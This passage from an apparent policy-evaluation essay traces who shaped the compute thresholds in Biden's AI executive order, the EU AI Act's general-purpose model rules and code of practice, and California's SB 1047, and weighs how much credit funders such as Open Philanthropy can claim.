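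Companies had also asked for rules, but they disagreed about which ones. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, opposed licensing in June because it "looks like picking winners". In July seven AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, made voluntary commitments to the White House to test new models before release and to share information about risks. The commitments that concerned particular models covered only models more powerful than any then on the market. So by that summer the White House already had a policy aimed at the next generation of models, but it had no numerical threshold defining that generation.

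*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, proposed three building blocks for regulating the most capable models, which were safety standards, registration and reporting requirements, and ways to make companies comply. An appendix gave 10^26 FLOP as an example of a compute threshold. Several of the paper's 24 authors worked at GovAI and two were affiliated with the Center for a New American Security, both of which Open Philanthropy had funded. Others worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. If the paper influenced the White House, the companies share the credit, and a donor would have to work out whether the funded authors contributed anything that the company authors would not have.

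The last step before the order was in Congress, where Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced a framework that included licences for advanced AI. On 19 September, Alstott testified to a Senate subcommittee about catastrophic risks. By then Matheny had also recommended licensing to a House committee and in the *Washington Post*. In terms of preference attainment, RAND's leaders partly succeeded, because the order gave the government information about the largest models but no power to refuse them a licence.

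### Who chose 10^26?

The order gives neither a reason nor a source for the figure. Anderljung and colleagues are the obvious candidates, since they had published it less than four months earlier, but they offered it tentatively. They wrote that they had no "definite recommendation" on how to define the models that a law should cover. They described a compute threshold as one simple option, "for example, 10^26 FLOP", and later suggested exempting models below "(say)" the same number, so that small and academic developers would know the rules did not apply to them. They estimated that the compute alone would cost around $100 million at that level.

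Few other people had published such proposals. When Heim and Koessler reviewed the literature in 2024, they cited only four works that discussed governing AI through compute and suggested thresholds, and two of those had appeared after the order. Heim had co-written at least two of the four, so the review may have missed proposals from outside his circle. Even so, a White House official looking for a threshold in the summer of 2023 would have found little to read, much of it by people connected with GovAI.

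The order's wording is also similar to the paper's. Anderljung and colleagues listed four examples of dangerous capabilities: helping a non-expert to design and synthesise biological or chemical weapons, producing persuasive disinformation, carrying out catastrophic cyberattacks, and evading human control "through means of deception and obfuscation". The order's definition of a dual-use foundation model has three examples. It leaves out disinformation, adds radiological and nuclear weapons, and ends with evading human control "through means of deception or obfuscation". Two people are unlikely to arrive at that last phrase independently. The paper came out in July, but a revised version is dated 7 November, eight days after the order was signed. The phrase is evidence that the order borrowed from the paper only if it was in the July version, which still needs checking. Otherwise, Anderljung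 and colleagues could have taken it from the order.

Other details suggest that parts of the order did not come from the paper. Anderljung and colleagues deliberately excluded narrow models, such as one that makes pathogens more virulent, and suggested that more targeted rules might suit them better. The order covers some of those models with a lower threshold of 10^23 for models trained on biological data. Somebody else must have supplied that threshold, and probably the conditions for clusters as well. The rules for cloud companies take their definitions from an executive order of 19 January 2021, the last full day of Donald Trump's first term, when hardly anybody was lobbying for compute thresholds.

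The match on the main figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because anyone who wanted a round number for the next generation of models would probably have chosen 10^26. Heim and Koessler wrote that GPT-4 and a few other models had probably passed 10^25 operations by July 2024, and that no developer had officially reported a model above 10^26. They estimated that training compute grows about fourfold a year. At that rate, a developer needs about 20 months to go from 10^25 to 10^26, and more than three years to reach 10^27. A threshold of 10^25 would therefore have covered models already on sale, while 10^27 would have covered none for years. KSL's *When AI is powerful enough to be dangerous* reported that people who had crafted such rules saw them as an imperfect way to separate the best current systems from the next generation. The July 2023 commitments had already made the same distinction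 in words rather than as a number.

Later writers have tended not to discuss who chose 10^26. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) credits the general approach to Anderljung and colleagues, among others, and states that 10^26 "has emerged as a standard". That phrase describes how the number spread after somebody had picked it. That person could have been a White House official, a RAND researcher who had read Anderljung and colleagues' paper, or an employee of one of the companies. The best way to find out is to look for the order's more unusual details, such as the 10^23 threshold for models trained on biological data or the networking speed of 100 gigabits per second for clusters, in a draft from before October 2023. A think tank memo with those figures would be far better evidence of influence than one that matched only on 10^26.

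### RAND's part in the drafting

The main account of RAND's role is a December 2023 Politico article by Brendan Bordelon. Senator Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, summarised it in a letter to Matheny on 13 September 2024 (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). According to Cruz, Matheny acknowledged days before the order was signed that RAND had helped the White House draft it. A RAND spokesperson later described the help as initial recommendations for some provisions. Politico reported a larger role, in which RAND's senior information scientist and other staff provided "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in section 4, which contains the threshold.

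These accounts differ on how much RAND wrote, but not on whether it contributed. Matheny's acknowledgement is somewhat credible because he made it before the order became controversial, though the head of a think tank also has reason to present his staff as influential. The spokesperson's statement is harder to dismiss because RAND was under criticism by then and had good reason to play down its role, yet still acknowledged making recommendations.

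The coverage draws on fewer independent sources than its volume suggests. Lazzaro (2023), in *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington*, retold Politico's October article for readers of *Fortune* and added the claim that Open Philanthropy was acting "covertly". Cruz relied on Politico for most of what he wrote about RAND and the order. An evaluator who treated these accounts as separate confirmations would be counting Politico's reporting several times.

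Much of Politico's October article is also about Congress, but the White House wrote the order. The article describes more than a dozen fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy paid through the Horizon Institute, including one in the office of each of the three senators leading work on AI legislation with the majority leader. The Senate fellows may have shaped bills. Other fellows worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, where they could conceivably have commented on drafts of the order, though Politico did not report that they did.

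Accounts differ on how much Open Philanthropy gave RAND that year. Cruz cited $16 million, which is the sum of the April gift and the $10.5 million October gift. Politico also reported a $10 million gift in May for biosecurity work. This gift was probably separate, since its date, amount and purpose differ from those of the October gift, and it would bring the year's total to about $26 million. The order was nearly finished by October, so only the earlier gifts could have paid for much of the drafting. RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, said that the funder's money did not affect its recommendations and that strict guidelines prevent any funder from influencing its analysis.

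RAND's access to the White House predated these gifts. Matheny had held senior posts there from March 2021 to June 2022, and Alstott had worked alongside him. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny had also brought in Ben Buchanan to help write AI policy. Buchanan came from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a Georgetown University think tank that Matheny had founded. Open Philanthropy had given CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all of its funding. Records that the newspaper obtained under freedom of information law show that Georgetown continued to pay Buchanan's salary and the federal government reimbursed it every month, so Open Philanthropy was not paying for his work in the White House. Buchanan told the newspaper that he had followed all ethics rules and had answered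 only to the president and senior White House staff.

### The six recommendations in RAND's testimony

In the same letter, Cruz made the more precise claim that the order "captures all six of the policy recommendations" in a senior RAND official's testimony. The official was Alstott, who testified on 19 September 2023. If all six recommendations had been unusual and detailed, the match would be strong evidence that RAND and the White House had shared a draft.

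Cruz did not list the six recommendations when he made the claim. His footnote cites the testimony and the whole order for comparison. He did not match any recommendation to a clause or say whether the order had adopted it in full or in a weaker form. That distinction matters because the number of Muehlhauser's ideas in the order could be counted as five on a generous reading or none on a strict one.

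A perfect score is also weaker evidence of RAND's influence if the recommendations were general. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each of the six had an 80% chance of appearing somewhere in a 100-page order on AI even if RAND had never existed. If those chances were independent, all six would appear about 26% of the time. If each recommendation were specific enough to have only a 50% chance, all six would appear less than 2% of the time. A recommendation that the government should develop safety tests is the general kind, with a chance closer to 80%. A recommendation to use the Defense Production Act to require reports on training runs above a stated size would be much more specific than even the 50% kind.

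The timing also makes it unlikely that the White House took six provisions from Alstott's Senate testimony. He testified 41 days before the signing, when a long order that many agencies had to review must already have been well advanced. The White House could have added one provision in the final weeks, but six is unlikely. If RAND staff were helping with section 4 at the time, two other explanations for the match are better. Alstott may have given the same advice to the White House and the Senate, or he may have recommended to Congress what he knew the White House was about to do. Only the first would be evidence that RAND influenced the order, through its private drafts, but the testimony and the order would match in either case. Romney, one of the senators present, said that the testimony "underscored the fright that exists in my soul", but he had no part in writing the order.

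Cruz was also a hostile source. His letter tied the order to what he called a censorship campaign and described Open Philanthropy as the "charitable arm" of Anthropic and OpenAI. Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, was an early investor in Anthropic, but its money came from Moskovitz and his wife, not from the companies. But Cruz asked the right questions. He asked RAND to explain its role in detail and to name everyone there who had worked on the order or advised the government on it. With full answers and the drafts of the order, an investigator could see which sentences came from RAND and whether officials had asked for them.

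### What survives the tests

The evidence supports the claim that RAND contributed to the order. The claim passes the hoop test on dates and access, and RAND's own admission is close to a smoking gun. It is less certain that RAND wrote the threshold. Politico linked RAND staff to the section that contains it, but that section also covers many other subjects, such as critical infrastructure and tests for dangerous capabilities.

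It is much harder to show that the order would have lacked the threshold without the funded groups. The best argument starts from the Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which the White House published in October 2022. The Blueprint set out non-binding principles on discrimination, privacy, unsafe systems and the right to an explanation or a human alternative, and it had no reporting duty for large models. Some people in the AI safety community argued after the order was signed that it would have looked more like the Blueprint without people worried about catastrophe. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who co-wrote the Blueprint, told Politico that the focus on cataclysmic risks was "speculative science fiction". It is hard to imagine that he and others who shared his priorities would have included a clause on models that evade human control.

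But in the year between the two documents, governments everywhere began to look for ways to respond to AI, after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March. China issued rules for generative AI in 2023, including checks on training data and on what the models produce, although fears of human extinction had much less influence there. President Trump revoked Biden's order on his first day back in office, in January 2025, but in June 2026 he signed his own order on advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* notes that some of the new order's tasks resemble those in Biden's, and that the order expands voluntary oversight without requiring licences. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that the order directs agencies to develop a classified benchmarking process for advanced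 models. So an administration that had rejected Biden's approach still came to want the government to examine powerful models. This is only a loose guide to 2023, because by 2026 the models were far more capable and advocates had had almost three more years to make their case.

The evidence suggests that the White House would have asked large developers for some kind of information anyway. It was less certain to set a threshold in operations, because officials could instead have named the companies, or covered any model more powerful than those on the market, as they had in July. Few people were proposing compute thresholds, so the order probably wouldn't have had one without the circle that developed them. RAND's involvement probably wasn't necessary, since officials could still have read *Frontier AI Regulation*, called its authors, or asked the companies that employed several of them.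 The Blueprint argument therefore applies to a whole community, which included company employees and civil servants whom Open Philanthropy had never paid, and can't support a claim about one think tank.

Crediting Open Philanthropy's April 2023 grant would also require evidence that it paid for work on the order that RAND would not otherwise have done. RAND had existed since the 1940s, mostly on government contracts, and could have assigned a few researchers to a White House request without the grant. No public account shows that the training programme or the research fund that received the April grant paid for the drafting, and Alstott was already circulating his licensing proposal the month the grant arrived.

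In the previous section's invented Bayesian example, a matching text and a group's own draft put the chance that the group was necessary at about 38%, if officials often ask trusted outsiders to write up decisions they have already made. That assumption seems fair here, since Matheny and Alstott were former colleagues of the people they advised. If there was then a one in four chance that RAND's help depended on the gift, the example would put the chance that the gift was necessary for the threshold at about 9%.

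Open Philanthropy might have a better claim to credit through its earlier and much larger grants to CSET, where Matheny and Buchanan worked before they joined the White House. Those grants helped build the institution that gave them public standing in AI policy. But the Washington Examiner itself cautioned that donors often support people who already agree with them. Matheny and Buchanan were specialists in technology and security before the White House hired them, and both might have been hired with much the same views if another donor had funded their work.

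## Who got general-purpose models into the EU AI Act?

Officials in Brussels left many more dated drafts than the White House did, so it is easier to tell when an idea entered the EU AI Act than who put the threshold into Biden's order. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the law in April 2021. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, each wrote their own version. The three institutions then negotiated a final text in closed meetings called trilogues and reached a deal in December 2023. The Commission's proposal had no specific rules for general-purpose AI, and disagreement over adding them nearly made the final negotiations fail.

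### What the Act requires

The Act has two tiers of duties for providers of general-purpose AI models. All providers must document how they trained and tested the model, and give companies that build on it enough information to understand what it can and can't do. They must also have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the training content. Providers that release a model openly, including its weights, are exempt from the documentation duties unless the model poses systemic risk.

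The upper tier covers models with "systemic risk", which the Act ties to capabilities as great as those of the most advanced models. A provider whose model passes the threshold of 10^25 FLOP has two weeks to notify the Commission, and can argue for an exception. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, based on criteria such as the number of business users, and it can change the threshold.

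Providers in the upper tier must evaluate their models, including by trying to provoke dangerous behaviour. They must also assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attackers. These duties go well beyond the US order's reporting rules and are much closer to what many AI safety advocates wanted.

The Act leaves most of the detail to a code of practice. The code is voluntary, but until formal European standards exist, a company can follow it to show that it complies with the law. A company that doesn't follow the code has to show compliance in some other way.

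### Rules written before ChatGPT

The 2021 proposal regulated AI by its use. It banned a few uses and set strict requirements for "high-risk" ones, which the company responsible for the finished system had to meet. Kutterer (2024) notes in *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* that a company supplying a pre-trained model to someone else only had to cooperate.

General-purpose AI first appeared in a Council text in November 2021, during Slovenia's presidency of the Council, in a provision meant to exempt it. Article 52a of the draft placed the duties on whoever put a general-purpose system to a regulated use, and selling such a system did not by itself bring a company under the law.

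Not everyone who worried about advanced AI objected to exempting general-purpose systems from the Act. In *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, one reader warned that the exemption would let companies escape checks on the systems that most needed them. Another leaned towards supporting it, reasoning that a bad rule would be worse than none and that lawmakers could still write a good one later. So an evaluator can't assume that the whole AI safety community was pushing for what later became law.

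France took over the Council presidency in 2022 and reversed the approach. By June its draft had a new title that extended some of the high-risk duties to providers of general-purpose systems if customers might use those systems in high-risk ways. The Czech presidency kept the idea but left the details to later legislation. Ministers adopted the Council's position on 6 December 2022. Under that version, a provider could still avoid the duties by prohibiting high-risk uses in its terms.

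The claim that ChatGPT caused the first specific rules for general-purpose AI fails the hoop test on dates. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the ministers met. By then, the text they adopted was already complete, and the French draft was about five months old. *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, a journal article, attributes the debate on whether the technology needed specific laws to its unprecedented popularity, which may be true of the public debate.

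This doesn't mean that funded groups caused them. Earlier models may have been enough to alert officials, and one reader of the 2021 exemption immediately recognised OpenAI's GPT-3 in its definition. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from advanced AI, is an obvious candidate, but the recommendations in Future of Life Institute (2023) date from July 2023, more than a year after the French draft. To credit the institute with France's reversal, an evaluator would need an earlier proposal from the institute and preferably an official who remembered acting on that proposal.

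### Parliament's version and the revolt against it

Parliament moved more slowly than the Council, so it was still writing its position when ChatGPT became popular. The version it adopted on 14 June 2023 applied to "foundation models", a near-synonym for general-purpose models, regardless of how they were used. A new Article 28b required providers to identify and reduce foreseeable risks, with help from independent experts. Providers also had to register their models in an EU database and, if the models generated content, publish a summary of copyrighted training data, according to Inside Privacy's *EU Parliament's AI Act Proposals Introduce New Obligations for Foundation Models*.

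The release of ChatGPT is a much better explanation for this step. The Council had attached duties to high-risk uses. After the release, Parliament attached them to the models themselves, and the final Act does the same. Kutterer attributes the change partly to the delay, which let Parliament keep pace with the technology and with international debates on governing it.

At a trilogue on 24 October, negotiators seemed close to a compromise with stricter rules for the most powerful models. Parliament gave up its plan for uniform rules, according to Taylor Wessing's *AI Act at risk* (2023). The talks broke down on 10 November. Bareis (2023) reported that France, Germany and Italy had refused to accept tighter regulation of foundation models. On 18 November the three governments circulated a joint paper asking for a code of conduct instead of rules in the law. Business & Human Rights Resource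 Centre's *France, Germany and Italy push for codes of conduct* says they wanted sanctions only after systematic breaches, and cites a report that the entire law was at risk.

Large companies had been lobbying heavily. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying is derailing the AI Act* (2023) counted meetings about AI that year and found that 66% of those involving members of Parliament were with corporate interests, up from 56% in 2019 to 2022. The figure for senior Commission officials was 86%. The Observatory campaigns against corporate influence, and its figures measure access, which may not have changed anyone's mind. But they make it hard to argue that the rules passed because their opponents had no access to policymakers.

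European companies objected as well. The German developer Aleph Alpha signed the European AI Forum's *Regulation of Foundation Models / General Purpose AI in the EU AI Act* (2023), which warned of higher costs and slower product launches. France had written the first general-purpose rules in 2022, but a year later it led the opposition to a stronger version.

Negotiators met again on 27 November without making progress, but reached a deal on 8 December. The deal kept the binding rules in a form that was easier on smaller developers. A Council draft of 28 November would have required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it. By 6 December, that duty applied only to models with systemic risk.

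### When the compute figure appeared

The compute threshold has its own history, which falls entirely in 2023.

| Date | Text | What it did with compute |
|---|---|---|
| 14 June | Parliament's position | Made providers disclose the computing power they used and told a new AI Office to define a "large training run" |
| By 24 October | A report from the Spanish presidency of the Council | Proposed an upper tier for "very capable" models, defined by compute |
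| 30 October | US executive order | Set 10^26 operations as the main threshold for reporting |
| 28 November | Draft from the Spanish presidency | Presumed high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP |
| 6 December | Draft based on a Commission compromise | Lowered the figure to 10^25 FLOP |

The first row comes from Bas (2023), in *RCG Position Paper*, which quotes Parliament's text. That text makes it harder to trace the EU's threshold to *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung et al.), which gave 10^26 as an example. Parliament had already asked for thresholds on training runs when the paper came out in July, so Anderljung and colleagues could have influenced that clause only through earlier drafts or conversations.

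The US order can't explain the upper tier either, since the Spanish presidency had proposed one based on compute at least six days before Biden signed the order. But Morgan Lewis' *European Trilogue Session on EU AI Act Concludes with Questions Remaining* (2023) reported after the October trilogue that negotiators had yet to set criteria for the "high impact" models in that tier.

The number itself probably came from abroad. The earliest official EU draft known to contain a figure is the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), dated 28 November. It used the American figure of 10^26, 29 days after Biden signed the order. The Spanish presidency could have taken the number from the order, from Anderljung and colleagues, or from an adviser who knew both. If the White House also took it from their paper, a donor who counted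 the American and European thresholds as separate successes would count the paper's influence twice.

The Act's final threshold of 10^25 is harder to explain. Kutterer, citing an analysis by The Future Society, an AI governance nonprofit, writes that negotiators debated thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. Bas, writing for the catastrophic-risk organisation Riesgos Catastróficos Globales, had asked for 10^24, which only seven existing models exceeded. The final figure matches neither that request nor the example in *Frontier AI Regulation*.

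Negotiators may have lowered the threshold from 10^26 to keep leading models such as GPT-4 in the upper tier, but the drafts do not give a reason. In the November draft, a model could also enter the upper tier if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The European Commission's *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), from 6 December, no longer included this route. If the threshold had stayed at 10^26, the upper tier might then have been empty.

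Kutterer gives the AI governance community more credit. She writes that the "Center for AI Governance", presumably GovAI, introduced the idea of regulating capable models by compute, and that the Act adopted the "simple" approach in *Frontier AI Regulation*. Her footnote for the first claim cites a study of trends in training compute, not a proposal for a law. On the second, the Act uses the paper's method but a different compute threshold. The paper's coming before the Act also doesn't show that it influenced the Act, and Parliament's clause on large training runs predates the paper.

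### What each side wanted and got

Preference attainment doesn't clearly show who was responsible, because nearly everyone got something they wanted. The best example is Google's lobbying paper, *Considerations regarding a tiered approach for foundation models and general purpose AI* (October 2023). Google argued that compute was a poor measure of risk and that regulators should test what models can do, much as they crash-test cars. It wanted the Commission to leave the details to a code of practice developed with industry and other experts.

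| Who | What they wanted in 2023 | What the Act has |
|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute | No escape for providers that rule out high-risk uses, and a new EU agency | Duties that apply whatever the use, and an AI Office inside the Commission |
| Bas | A threshold of 10^24 FLOP and evaluations by independent experts | A threshold of 10^25 FLOP and evaluations by the provider |
| Google | No compute threshold, and a code of practice | A compute threshold and a code of practice |
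| European AI Forum | No tier based on compute, and no further duties for open models that meet transparency requirements | A tier based on compute, and fewer duties for open models below it |
| France, Germany and Italy | A code of conduct, with no sanctions at first | Binding duties, a code as one way to meet them, and no fines until August 2026 |

The advocates won on the central question of whether to have binding duties for the most capable models. The companies and the three governments did better on how the duties would work. The advocates' success looks larger given that, if the talks had failed, there might have been no law at all before the European elections of June 2024. The legal scholar Hacker (2023) welcomed the deal but thought that the basic duties were toothless and that even models at 10^24 FLOP were too risky to leave to self-regulation.

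It is less clear how much the advocates contributed to that result. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, says that safety groups mainly pushed for the general-purpose rules, and that they joined a broader civil society coalition at the last minute to save the whole law. This is weak evidence of influence, because it shows that the groups were active at the right time, but Parliament's lead negotiators, Dragoș Tudorache and Brando Benifei, were already defending their own rules. According to IAPP's *AI Act co-rapporteurs to pitch 'high-impact' criteria*, the two had drafted four criteria with firm thresholds for the November talks.

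Some people involved in funding AI policy work have argued that the Future of Life Institute and The Future Society complemented each other. In March 2023 the institute published an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models. They say the controversy gave policymakers a reason to listen, which made The Future Society's conversations with them more productive. That is plausible, but the letter came four months after ChatGPT's release, when policymakers had plenty of other reasons to listen.

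Several donors funded the coalition. The Future of Life Institute's largest gift was a 2021 cryptocurrency donation from Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin, so Open Philanthropy would have a weak claim to the institute's work in Brussels. It has a better claim through GovAI and the paper *Frontier AI Regulation*. Other foundations funded groups that cared more about discrimination, surveillance and workers' rights. The European AI & Society Fund, which makes grants to such groups, celebrates its grantees' "transformative work" in *Our impact in 2024*. If each of these donors claimed the Act as its own success, the same law would be counted many times.

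The evidence is strongest that the first general-purpose rules came from the French presidency, and that ChatGPT and Parliament led to binding rules on models. Funded groups may have been necessary to keep those binding rules in November 2023, when three of the largest member states wanted to remove them and a little extra pressure could have mattered. Showing this would take testimony from a negotiator who had been ready to give way, or a message from a negotiator asking a group for help.

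### The code of practice

The role of funded experts is much clearer in the code of practice. The Commission appointed independent chairs and vice-chairs to draft it, and hundreds of companies, academics and civil society groups commented. Markus Anderljung of GovAI, the lead author of *Frontier AI Regulation*, was a vice-chair. His name appears on the code's safety and security chapter, along with that of Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and one of the best-known researchers to warn of catastrophic risks from AI.

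The Commission published the code on 10 July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright are for all providers of general-purpose models, while the safety and security chapter is only for those in the upper tier. Signatories to that chapter agree to write a framework that sets in advance how much risk they will accept, and to test each model for four dangers: cyberattacks, loss of human control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They also send the AI Office a report on each model's risks. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the code. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

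Later that month, Commission guidelines added another compute threshold. As a rule of thumb, a model counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. A company that modifies someone else's model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute.

A named drafter is nearly conclusive evidence of influence on the code's text, and there is no comparable evidence for the AI Act. But it doesn't show how different the code would have been with another vice-chair. The Commission chose from a field of qualified applicants, and the Act already specified which duties the code had to cover. A donor to GovAI would need to find a commitment that Anderljung proposed and that his co-chairs would otherwise have left out.

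Industry also contributed to the drafting. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that large technology companies succeeded in weakening the code, and reports that Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper. *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, by Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk, defended the timetable against calls for delay. Caroli had spent ten years as an adviser to Benifei, and Uuk leads the Future of Life Institute's work on EU policy. They argued in part that the rules reflect what many companies already do. That is a good argument that the code is practical, but it also implies that the code changed those companies' behaviour less than a donor might hope. The code may matter more for companies that had no such practices, or that would otherwise drop them under competitive pressure.

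### The 2026 simplification law and enforcement

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, although models already on the market by then have until August 2027 to comply. In 2026 the EU amended the Act with a simplification law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on 27 July, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

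The amendments mainly delay other parts of the Act, including the rules on high-risk uses, which were the core of the original proposal. Those rules now start on 2 December 2027, and the rules for AI in products already subject to safety law start on 2 August 2028 (DLA Piper, 2026). The rules on general-purpose models kept their timetable, although they were added late and bitterly contested. Sidley's *EU Lawmakers Reach Provisional Agreement to Delay Key EU AI Act Obligations* reports that the amendments also clarify the AI Office's role, which will include supervising AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

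The Commission has been able to enforce the general-purpose rules since 2 August 2026. Through the AI Office, it can request information, evaluate models, and order a provider to reduce a risk or, in extreme cases, withdraw a model from the European market. A company that refuses a request for information or an evaluation can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, according to the EU AI Act Newsletter, which the Future of Life Institute publishes.

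By early October 2026 these powers were two months old. Regulators normally request documents and hear the company's side before imposing a fine, so even an active AI Office would have had little time to complete a case. According to the newsletter, the early signs were likely to be less dramatic, such as which issues the Office took up first and whether it was more lenient with companies that had signed the code.

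A more immediate concern is whether the Office can check what companies tell it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) points out that regulators rely on developers' own figures for training compute and have no independent technical way to verify them. The Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, warned that weak enforcement capacity could make the Act ineffective in practice.

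Philanthropists have begun to pay for some of that capacity. Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes a $500,000 grant to FAR.AI, a research nonprofit, to develop tests of whether models manipulate people, as part of a consortium working for the AI Office. Another $200,000 went to Apart Research for a six-month project to produce measurements the Office could use. An earlier FAR.AI test had found that Google's Gemini would, when asked, try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. According to Founders Pledge, after FAR.AI disclosed this, Google built its own tests and cut the model's compliance with such requests by more than 50 percentage points.

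That account comes from the donor, and Google might have found the problem itself. But these grants have a specific product and an identifiable user, so outsiders will eventually be able to check whether the AI Office used the tests in a decision about a particular model.

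## Did the campaign for California's SB 1047 set AI safety law back or bring it forward?

In California, a bill's sponsor is an outside group that brings the proposal to a legislator and campaigns for it. The official analysis of a bill names its sponsors, so it is much easier to see who was behind SB 1047 than who wrote the compute thresholds in Washington and Brussels. SB 1047's sponsors got it through both houses in August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later. People who wanted such laws still disagree about whether the campaign helped. It may have given the technology industry a reason to organise against every later bill, or led to the narrower measures that followed in California, New York and Illinois.

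### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced the bill in February 2024. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), defined a "covered model" as one that took more than 10^26 operations to train, using computing worth more than $100 million at market prices. The two tests roughly coincided at first, since *Frontier AI Regulation* had estimated that 10^26 operations cost around $100 million. But if the price of computing halved, a developer could use twice as many operations before the bill applied. From 2027 a state agency could change the number of operations, while the dollar figure would rise only with inflation.

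The bill's 10^26 threshold matches the one in Biden's executive order of a few months earlier, as do the network speed and capacity in its definition of a computing cluster. The drafters almost certainly took these numbers from the order, so a donor shouldn't count the bill's threshold as a separate success.

The bill required a developer, before training a covered model, to secure it against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a safety protocol describing how it would test for dangers. The shutdown duty applied only to copies the developer still controlled, so a company that had released its weights would not have had to recall them. The developer had to publish the protocol, with redactions, and follow it. From 2026 it also had to hire an outside auditor every year. It had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours, and it could not punish employees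 who reported dangers. Cloud companies had to check the identity and purpose of customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

SB 1047 went furthest beyond the executive order in its rule on release. Under the order, a company could report alarming test results and release the model anyway. SB 1047 prohibited release if there was an "unreasonable risk" that the model would cause or materially enable a "critical harm". The bill defined critical harms as mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from a model acting with little human supervision; and other harms of comparable severity.

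The attorney general could sue for damages or ask a court to order a company to stop. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the penalty could reach 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, or 30% for later violations. For a model that barely met the cost threshold, the maximums were $10 million and $30 million.

### Sponsors, amendments and votes

The three sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The first is the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, a charity that received more than $9 million in general support from Open Philanthropy in 2022 and 2023. Those grants went to the charity rather than its lobbying arm, as American tax law encourages. The other two sponsors had broader concerns. Economic Security California Action campaigns on economic power and inequality, and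 Encode began as a youth group opposed to biased algorithms. Any credit Open Philanthropy claims for the bill therefore depends on one of the three sponsors, and on the assumption that its money for research and general costs made the lobbying possible.

Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins (2024), in *Comparative Global AI Regulation*, counted ten major revisions to SB 1047. The largest concessions came in August, after Anthropic asked for changes. Wiener replaced the proposed state agency for frontier models with a board within an existing agency. He also removed criminal penalties for false statements, narrowed the attorney general's power to sue before any harm had occurred, and lowered the standard for developers from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care". Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital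 firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed.

The Assembly passed the bill by 48 votes to 16 and the Senate by 30 to 9, according to the encyclopedia article *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*. Overriding a veto in California takes two-thirds of each house, or 54 of the 80 Assembly members and 27 of the 40 senators. The bill had enough votes for an override in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly, and California's legislators almost never override a veto.

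### Newsom's reasons, and whether a vetoed bill counts

In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models. Smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous, he wrote, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data, and applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. But he rejected the argument that there was no problem to solve, and wrote that "safety protocols must be adopted", that California shouldn't wait for a catastrophe, and that a California-only approach might well be justified if Congress did nothing.

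Wiener responded that companies building the technology now "face no binding restrictions from U.S. policymakers", as Legal Dive reported.

Policy uptake includes bills as well as laws, so SB 1047 counts, but a tally that gives it the same weight as the EU AI Act is misleading. An evaluator would do better to record how far each proposal got: introduced, passed by one house, passed by both, signed, or in force. SB 1047 passed both houses, which is much further than most bills get. The vote shows that a majority of legislators would go on record against some of the state's largest companies, although some may have found it easy to vote yes because they expected a veto. The governor did veto the bill, so no developer ever had to comply with it. Any effect on risk would have to come from later laws or from the campaign's effect on the politics of AI.

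### Leicht's case that the campaign backfired

The best argument that the campaign backfired is in Leicht's December 2024 essay, written two months after the veto. He argued that advocates had tried to do too much with the attention that followed ChatGPT's release, and that SB 1047 had left behind "a galvanized opposition to AI safety policy". Most of the bill's critics, including smaller companies and academics who favour open models, had still opposed it after Wiener's concessions. Leicht expected them to be more effective next time, because they now knew each other and knew which arguments worked.

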